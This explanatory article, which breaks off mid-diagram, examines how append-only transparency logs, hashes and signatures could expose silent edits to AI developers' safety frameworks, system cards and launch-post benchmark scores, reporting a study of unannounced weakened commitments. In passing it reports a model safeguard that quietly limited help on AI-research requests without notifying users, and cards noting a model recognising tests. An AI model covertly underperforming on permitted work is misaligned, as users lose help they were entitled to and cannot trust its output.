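# Append-only transparency logs for AI safety claims and model documentation

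## Safety documents, hashes and signatures: the background

An append-only transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but cannot shorten or rewrite without leaving evidence. Web browsers have relied on such logs since the 2010s to record the certificates that authenticate websites. The same technique could record the documents in which AI developers describe their models' capabilities, dangers and safeguards. Each time a developer published or revised a document, the log would gain a dated, signed entry, and the entries for earlier versions would remain.

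AI developers currently publish their safety documents on websites they control, where they can replace or withdraw them at any time. Later readers see only the latest version and any older versions the developer has kept online. What a transparency log would add depends on what the documents are and on how much readers can establish without one, using two simpler tools, hashes and digital signatures.

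### The documents and their readers

A system card (Google's term is "model card") is the document a developer publishes about a released model, with its test results, known risks and safeguards. Cards vary widely in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, runs past 300 pages and covers topics from help with biological weapons to signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long web page on a site it keeps for such material. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews".

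Developers also put evaluation results in the blog posts that announce a model. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another post, OpenAI summarised the safety findings and referred readers to the card for the rest. One release can leave related claims in several places, and the numbers may not match. OpenAI warns in both the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card that comparison scores for older models may differ from those published at their launch, because it has since tested later versions of them.

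A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, covering more than one model, on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. It traces the practice to September 2023 and to a May 2024 summit in Seoul where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks; a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework,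 to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules.

Cards and frameworks depend on each other. In the Astra card, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI states that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The meaning of that claim depends on how the Preparedness Framework defines "Critical". About two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was rewriting that framework. Anyone who later wants to know what OpenAI was claiming on 3 September will need the framework text that applied that day, which may differ from the version then on the company's site.

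The developer writes these documents and decides what to publish and where, though outside testers contribute (METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both did so for Fable 5). Even proposals for regulation tend to leave the documents in the company's custody. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" its framework, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for a site "registered to and maintained by the AI company".

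Safety documents have several kinds of readers. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, point to hospitals, schools and public agencies, which use AI systems but know little about a model's risks or what changed between versions. Auditors compare what a company did with what it committed to do, so they need the wording of the commitment. Regulators consult the frameworks for the same reason, as Zhu (2026) observes in *Silent Revision*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a problem that record-keeping cannot fix: many commitments are so vague that an outsider can hardly tell whether the company kept them.

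Journalists also use the documents and notice when one is missing. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" a week earlier, and almost a year earlier the company had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, now lists the card as "updated" on 27 June 2025 but does not give the date it first appeared.

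### What an address and a version number leave open

A web address identifies a location on a server, and the server's owner can replace the file there without breaking any links. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that the developers had replaced with changed text at the same address or under the same version label. Two people who downloaded the same developer's framework could therefore have different documents with the same name.

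Pages that show a date are only a little better. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) is dated 22 September 2025, and a line beneath the date reads "Updated April 17, 2026". In the opening, Google DeepMind is still publishing the framework's third iteration "today". Readers can tell that somebody edited the post, but not which sentences are from September and which are from April.

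PDF files have the same problem. Two copies of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 carry the same title and cover date, February 2026, so citing the card by title and date does not identify a single text. The first copy has no changelog, while the later copy has one that runs to 6 March. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after improved checks caught three more instances of cheating. A commitment to write reports on sabotage risk for "all future models" above a certain capability became a commitment for "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said restored the wording of its original promise. Anthropic declared these edits, and a careful reader can find them in the later copy.

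A version number is less reliable than it looks, because the publisher decides when to change it. Anthropic moved its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.1 to 2.2 to amend a footnote, and by July 2026 it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), by contrast, has a month on its cover and a notice that model cards may change "from time-to-time". Both practices are reasonable, but neither prevents a company from editing the text without updating the version number or date.

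Some companies keep old versions of their frameworks public. Google DeepMind lists four dated versions, and Anthropic links to earlier versions, several with a redline that marks every textual change from the version before. Outsiders also keep lists, such as METR's *Published company policies*, which indexes frameworks with their dates. A company could still replace an old file in its own archive as easily as a current one.

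A one-word edit can change the risk level that a safety document reports. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card to rate the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as "very low" instead of "low". The correction made the summary consistent with the rest of the card, which already had "very low", but the two phrases are separate grades on Anthropic's scale. In the card for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low" and cited recent incidents as the reason.

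### Hashes

Suppose that a made-up safety framework contains this sentence:

> We will pause training if a model crosses this threshold.

Some months later the company replaces "will" with "may". The page looks the same, but the sentence is no longer a promise. A reader who only roughly remembers the old wording will probably not notice the change.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a fixed public procedure. Anyone who kept a file's old hash can detect an edit by computing the hash again and comparing the two. The widely used procedure SHA-256 pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It then mixes each block into a running state of 256 bits through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining, so that a difference in a single bit spreads through the whole state. The final state is written as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The same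 file gives the same 64 characters on every computer, but changing "will" to "may" in a sentence gives a hash that resembles the old one no more than a random string would.

A real pair gives an idea of how thorough the change is. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks edits to companies' documents, recorded these fingerprints for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card page in late August and early September 2026:

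`aea24a94e2674486027db92ffe7e260ded93844b0f021f0365577cf396b34c32`

`4021f6a83ba9c2e0273590df94adfc22fa468cc2d268a91695153e59e3ba14c9`

The strings agree in 4 of their 64 positions, the number expected by chance with sixteen possible characters. OpenAI had only removed two links to older blog posts and added a link to a new one, leaving the safety content unchanged. The size of the difference between two hashes therefore doesn't indicate the size or importance of the edit. To tell a swapped link from a withdrawn promise, somebody has to compare the two texts. Somebody must therefore have kept both, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

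A hash is nearly ideal for checking that two people hold the same file. Zhu recorded a SHA-256 hash for each file in the collection so that other researchers can confirm they have the same document before arguing about its contents. The hash covers the whole file, not only its wording, so exporting the same text to PDF twice will often give two different hashes, because a PDF can store the time it was created.

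A collision, a pair of different files with the same hash, would defeat the method. A company with such a pair, one text with "will" and one with "may", could swap them without changing the hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and a blind search for a collision would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. Attacks that exploit weaknesses in a hash procedure can need far fewer attempts. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google used such an attack to produce two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older procedure. Records meant to last for decades need a hash procedure that still resists attack, and a way to move to a new one.

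### Signatures

A hash does not show who created it. If the company posts the hash of its framework next to the framework, anyone who can change the document, including an intruder on the company's server, can also change the hash. A digital signature ties the document to the holder of a particular key.

The company first generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps to itself and a public key that it publishes. To sign the framework, its software computes the document's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature, a string of characters. A reader's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the document. The check is designed to succeed only if the signature came from the matching secret key and the document has not changed since it was signed. If someone later changes "will" to "may" in the document, the check fails.

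A signature thus adds the identity of whoever vouched for the text. The company cannot easily disown the "will" sentence later, short of claiming that someone stole its key. (The reader does have to know, from some other source, that the public key really belongs to the company.)

Hashes and signatures do not show when a file was signed or whether another version exists. Suppose the company signs the framework with "will" in it on 1 March. On 1 June it signs a version with "may" instead, types "1 March" at the top, and puts that file at the old address. Both signatures are genuine, and both files pass every check. A reader who has only the June file cannot tell from it when the company signed it, because the date is part of the text the company chose to sign. The reader also cannot tell that the March version exists, because a hash or signature covers only one file. Detecting a silent change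 requires comparing two files, and the reader has usually seen only one.

### The argument for a log

A log would close these gaps by publicly recording the order of the signed versions. Its operator uses a hash tree to combine the hashes of all the entries into a single value, which would change if anyone tampered with an old entry. The argument for keeping such a log of AI safety documents has five premises and a conclusion.

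1. Developers enter every version of the documents in the log.
2. Nobody, the log's operator included, can alter or remove an old entry unnoticed.
3. Everyone sees the same log, and someone reads it.
4. Readers can tie each entry to its signer and to the right model.
5. A detected change has consequences for the developer.

Therefore silent changes become detectable, and for that reason rarer.

The made-up framework shows why each premise is needed. If the company enters the March text but not the June one, the log will contain the promise but no record that it was withdrawn. If the operator can delete the March entry as a favour to the company, the June text will look like the original.

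Even if both entries exist and nobody can alter them, the operator might show regulators a list that ends in March and customers a list that begins in June, and each list would look sound to the people who saw it. The third premise therefore requires a single shared log. It also requires someone to read the log, since a change that anyone could find may go unnoticed for years if nobody looks.

The fourth premise matters most for system cards, because a model's name is as imprecise as a version number. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its Codex and Work products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses the same name for both and distinguishes them by month. If an entry were labelled only "GPT-5.6 Sol", a hospital could not tell whether the test results applied to the version it was using.

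The first four premises show that silent changes are "detectable". The fifth is needed to show that they become "rarer", because a company has no reason to keep "will" in its policy if it expects to lose nothing when a customer, reporter or regulator notices the word is missing. The consequence might be a lost contract, an embarrassing article or a fine. It need not stop the company from changing its policy. A company that still wants "may" can make the change and announce it, and that would count as a success for the log because the change would no longer be silent.

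## Silent changes: what counts as one and how often they happen

A silent change is a change to a published document that the publisher's account of its revisions does not identify. That account can be a changelog, a table of versions, a redline or an announcement post. Newspaper articles and remarks by employees speaking personally do not count, because Zhu asks what someone would learn from the company's own publications alone. A change can be silent whether it was an editor's slip or a deliberate retreat.

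In the made-up framework, "We will pause training" became "We may pause training". If the company's June changelog reads "minor edits throughout", the change is silent. If it reads "pausing is now at our discretion", the company has announced the change, even if the change is unwelcome. An entry such as "revised our rules on pausing" is harder to classify, because readers would know where to look but would have to compare the two texts to learn that the promise had become weaker.

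Only a minority of edits are material, meaning that they alter what the company claims or promises. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it affects at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, and what follows from a given result. For binding strength, Zhu ranks "must" and "will" above "intend to" and "aim to", which rank above "may" and "could". Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the company had guaranteed every item on it, but not if the list begins with "for example", because the rule still holds without the item.

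Silent changes take several forms:

- A company replaces a file at the same address or under the same version label.
- A company issues a new version, and its changelog leaves a change out. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0 it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the difference in Anthropic's account.
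- A company names only the class of thing that changed. Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
- A company withdraws an old version, so that nobody can check the changelog against it.
- A company moves a commitment into another document. Anthropic's policy used to contain plans for independent security audits. Version 3.0 came out without them, and a vaguer passage on security testing appears in a separate compliance document. Nothing in the announcement connected the two.

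xAI is a special case, because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu gives these changes their own code and calculates no rate for them, since there is no account to compare with the text.

### Zhu's count

Zhu set out to measure how much of a revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected 43 framework versions and re-uploaded files from twelve developers, along with every changelog, redline and announcement Zhu could find. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared the versions in twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment.

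Zhu looked for each commitment from the older text in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu then searched the newer text for commitments with no predecessor. This comparison produced 710 entries. For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu labelled the change "announced" if so, "partially announced" if the account named the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" otherwise.

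The two rates differ in how they treat the middle group:

> strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes, and they contain 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate counts partial announcements as silent, which gives 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, which gives 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The strict rate is more useful to someone who cares about one particular promise, because a class-level entry would not show what happened to it. The lenient rate suits a reader who would see such an entry and then compare the documents.

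| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
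| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Long accounts were not much better than short ones. The strict rate fell more consistently with the number of separate items in a changelog (rank correlation −0.58) than with length in words (−0.24), though eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Announcement posts left 70% of changes unidentified, compared with 61% for itemised changelogs, but the difference was not statistically significant in Zhu's test.

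The 392 changes exclude five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline. A redline shows every difference in the text, so Zhu automatically scores these revisions at zero. Zhu checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic identified only three of the five in its other two accounts of the revision. The 64% therefore describes revisions for which the company relied on its own summary, including Anthropic's largest, from 2.2 to 3.0.

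A change shown in a redline is not silent by the definition used here, but most people can still miss it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level on its scale of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped the promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's version history did not mention the removal, but a redline linked from the same page showed it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the published descriptions of major changes.

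The reliability of Zhu's percentages depends on the coding. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu, the only human coder, reviewed the disputed entries. As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it, below the customary minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

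Even so, the strict rate was fairly stable. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. The overall strict rate was 67% in an earlier round of coding and 64% in the final one. Between those rounds, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. It is therefore safer to say that accounts fail to identify more than half of material changes than to say that they omit 30% entirely.

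The rate of silent changes also depends on the unit of counting. If a company rewrites one section and mentions it once, counting by commitment may give several silent changes where counting by section gives none. When Zhu counts by section, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%. Zhu did not apply the method to standards in other regulated industries, so there is nothing to compare these rates with.

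### OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Zhu traced 41 commitments from the Beta. OpenAI kept nine without a material change, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or relocated the other thirty. Version 2 also added ten new commitments, which brings the total to 42 material changes.

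OpenAI supplied a changelog with twelve numbered items. Zhu judged that the changelog and the rest of OpenAI's account announced 18 of the 42 changes, partially announced 14, and left 10 silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 24 of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate is 10 of 42, or 24%.

One of the announced changes substantially loosens the policy. Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this in item 11 of the changelog.

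Two other changes appear in none of the account's twelve items. In the Beta, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, to deepen outside testing. Version 2 keeps only a clause on third-party evaluation that OpenAI can apply at its discretion. It also adds a footnote under which models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A government tester who had relied on the access commitment would have had to compare the two documents to find out that it was gone.

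Coding even this pair required judgement. Zhu first coded the access commitment as removed, then recoded it as weakened after three repeat runs matched it to the discretionary clause, though the change was silent under either code.

### Weakened commitments and missing explanations

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Both percentages exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so they do not establish that the frameworks became weaker overall.

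Companies seem to describe weakenings less fully than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, against 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that companies omitted entirely, the shares were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies gave only a class-level mention to 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings, which accounts for most of the gap on the strict reading. That would fit a company that writes "we revised our thresholds" when it loosens them and "we added a new threshold" when it tightens them. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures.

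The evidence for this difference is weaker than Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) suggests, because the test treats the changes as independent although they come from only eight revisions. Much of the difference also comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, none of the 23 weakenings was fully announced, compared with 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, 65% of weakenings (107 of 164) and 59% of strengthenings (22 of 37) in Zhu's data were not fully announced. With so few strengthenings, that six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

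Stelling and colleagues had already examined one of the Google DeepMind revisions closely. Google DeepMind and xAI each issued a new version of their framework while the team was scoring frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy) "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models, whereas under version 3.0 safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". One threshold for automated AI research changed from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to a comparison with "historical rates", with no number. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

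xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August the policy provided only that xAI "may" give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify".

Some of these edits could be improvements. A company might learn that it set a threshold badly, or simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but complain that without a changelog and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell improvements from weakened commitments.

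They cite version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a better example, because the company argued at length for dropping its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Yet by Zhu's count, 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. A reader could finish Anthropic's account of about 14,000 words without learning that the company had also dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change, because a company can explain one decision fully and still leave other changes out.

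### Files replaced under the same label

Of the changes in Zhu's collection, a transparency log would expose the nine replaced files most directly. Each would have two entries with the same title and version number but different hashes, so readers could see that the file had changed without interpreting a changelog.

Nearly all nine changes were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname in one file and added a note about a fixed link in another. OpenAI changed a dash and a comma, and removed a duplicated passage. Anthropic's policy gained a link in one version and lost a line from the table of contents in another. Microsoft repaired broken characters. Magic, a smaller developer, replaced the benchmark scores behind one of its thresholds without changing the threshold. xAI deleted "AISI", the abbreviation for an AI safety institute, from a list of organisations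 that had helped choose topics for its biological-weapons filter.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is the exception. The company released version 1.1 in February 2025, and Zhu found a different file, dated 28 March, with the same version number. Meta had deleted "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so a model that only equalled the most capable systems was no longer in scope. Meta had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model. It published no account of either change.

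In the text, Zhu counts two of the nine re-uploads as material, but the underlying table marks two *passages* as material, both in this one Meta file, so the correct count is one file in nine. Whether an edit is material can be a close call. In the same file, Meta changed an "i.e." to an "e.g.", which turned a complete list of criteria into a set of examples, and Zhu coded the change as immaterial.

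One in nine is a poor guide to how often companies do this, because Zhu could detect a replacement only where an earlier copy had survived, often in a web archive, and may have missed others. But the proportion does suggest that most alerts from a log would be about small changes, such as those to surnames and commas.

### Withdrawn versions

Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, only the latest was available on the site that hosts them.

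The entries list individual changes, but they are hard to use without the texts of the versions they describe. For version 1.1, of March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". For version 1.2, of June, it wrote that it had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Neither entry gives the old or new wording, or shows whether the thresholds became easier or harder to cross.

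The missing texts also make it harder to trace commitments from one document to another. When Anthropic removed the security-audit plans from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the December 2025 version of the compliance framework was current, but Zhu had to look for the relocated commitment in the July 2026 version. No one can tell from the public record whether Anthropic moved the commitment in February or let it lapse and added something similar later.

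Anthropic's changelog may list every change accurately, but readers can't check it without the missing texts. A log that held only hashes would not recover those texts.

### System cards after release

Zhu left out system cards because they report on one model at one time. But system cards also change after release, and Anthropic's changelogs record many of the changes. The two copies of the Opus 4.6 card described earlier also give different scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected one test condition from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", which changes what the reported result means.

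Some corrections concern how a model was trained. In the changelog for the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic admitted that it had trained the model on a mixture of the public training and public test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It had previously reported using only the public training set. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set, on which it had not trained the model.

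A developer can declare a change and still describe it inaccurately. When Anthropic added "frontier" to the sabotage-report commitment in the Opus 4.6 card, it said it was matching the original in the Opus 4.5 card. But the original covers future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and the corrected version omits "clearly", which makes it slightly stricter. Anyone can find this minor discrepancy because both cards remain public.

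A more contentious example is a change to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the card for that model described the new threshold as a clarification, while Anthropic's own policy called it a revision. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz considers this a weakening because fewer models would qualify. Someone who read only the card would have known that the wording had changed but misjudged how much.

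Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card because it had changed the product. In the version of 9 June 2026, it disclosed measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests to help build advanced language models, as Willison (2026) pointed out the next day. The model would not notify the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and stated, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The revised card of 11 June describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an older model, and users of Anthropic's apps receive a notice.

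Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the changelog that it had rewritten the description and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, and it listed the sections affected by the rewrite. But it did not reproduce the footnote there or mention that the earlier safeguard worked without notifying users. Someone who wanted to know what Anthropic had originally disclosed would need the file from 9 June or a blog post that quoted it. The changelog also has an entry for "Minor formatting corrections and standardization", which could cover any number of edits.

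Automated counts do not solve this problem. In *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), the tracking service ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences in a single update. It rated the severity as low, and the changes it listed included corrections to spacing, punctuation and page numbering. ConductAtlas also saved a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card that includes a note dated 24 April 2026, the day after publication. In the note, OpenAI said it had added information about safeguards for developers' access to the model, but it did not specify which sentences were new.

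### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

Evaluation results can change much faster than a framework. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies to follow OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra over about thirty hours. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down, and then republished it with different numbers. It made more changes the next day.

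| Test | Model | First version, 3 September | Republished version, 3 September | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
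| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's internal ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Several edits made Astra look better. In the original figures, GPT-5.6 Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra, and in the republished ones, nearly five times as often. Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from about 10 points to nearly 20, then fell to about 15. But OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare test, Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

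An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The company said it had "made fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimates. It was considering returning Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI first said it had taken the post down because of a fault in its publishing system, then because of an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

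Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had moved so close to a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious, saying that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also said the Astra system card gives "barely any details" of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether 2% was an error, a different setup or a lucky run.

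OpenAI's explanation may be entirely right, and the edits could still be silent changes. A correction is silent if the publisher's account doesn't identify it, even when the new number is better than the old one. OpenAI gave its reasons to a reporter, and Forlini mentions no list of changes in the post itself. Anthropic's BrowseComp correction was only a quarter of a point, but the changelog has both scores, the date and the reason. Chen would like something similar to become the norm, with companies reporting what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. (The score of 98.6% on another test, ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI had sent to journalists before the launch, is a different matter. It became 99.99% in the live post, but an embargoed draft is not a published document.)

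Keeping only the first and last versions of a page isn't enough, as the hallucination figures also show. Both figures had returned to their original values by the evening of 4 September, so a comparison of the original post with the latest one would have found no change in them. Yet the 2% figure was on the page when many launch-day readers could first open it.

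## How an append-only log proves that old entries were not altered

A record of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra would need at least three entries, and the middle one would show the 2% hallucination rate that appeared only briefly. If the record's keeper could delete that entry without anyone noticing, the record would be little better than the page itself.

The operator of an append-only log can edit old entries on its own computers. To make such edits detectable, it regularly publishes a short value computed from every entry so far. Anyone who has kept an old value can check whether the current log still begins with the entries used to compute that value.

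### From a list to a chain

The simplest record is a web page that lists a hash for each version of a document. A reader with a copy of a version can check that its hash is on the list. But the operator can edit the list as easily as a developer can edit a system card, and only a reader who had saved the whole list would notice the change.

A hash chain reduces what the reader has to save to a single value. Take four versions of the made-up framework, a, b, c and d. The operator hashes the first file, joins the result to the hash of the second file, hashes the pair, and continues in the same way:

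> h1 = H(a)
>
> h2 = H(h1 ‖ H(b))
>
> h3 = H(h2 ‖ H(c))
>
> h4 = H(h3 ‖ H(d))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The last value, h4, depends on all four files. If the operator alters c, h3 changes, and so does h4. A reader who wrote down h4 in April can recompute the chain in June and detect the change.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed chains of this kind for dating documents. They cited a precedent on paper, the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or insert an entry without leaving traces.

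Chains are slow to check. Suppose a log has a million entries and a reader knows only the latest value. To prove that c is the third entry, the operator has to supply h2 and the hashes of all 999,997 later entries, about 32 megabytes, so that the reader can recompute the chain up to the latest value. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

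### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, remains. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) applied such trees to dating documents and reduced the work of checking one document among N from as many as N steps to about log₂ N.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses a hash tree that can keep growing. Its original specification was RFC 6962, part of a numbered series of internet protocol documents. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced it in December 2021. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the mechanism could log any kind of binary data. The programming language Go (2019) already uses the same design for a database of software package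 hashes.

Suppose the made-up company has entered its four framework versions in such a log. Version c, from 1 March, contains the promise that the company "will" pause training. Version d, from April, only corrects an email address. For simplicity, the entries are the files themselves, though a log that stored only their hashes would work the same way.

The operator first hashes each file with the byte 00 in front of it. It then hashes the results in pairs, with the byte 01 in front:

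> A = H(00 ‖ a), B = H(00 ‖ b), C = H(00 ‖ c), D = H(00 ‖ d)
>
> AB = H(01 ‖ A ‖ B), CD = H(01 ‖ C ‖ D)
>
> root = H(01 ‖ AB ‖ CD)

```
          root
         /    \
       AB      CD
      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D
     |    |  |    |
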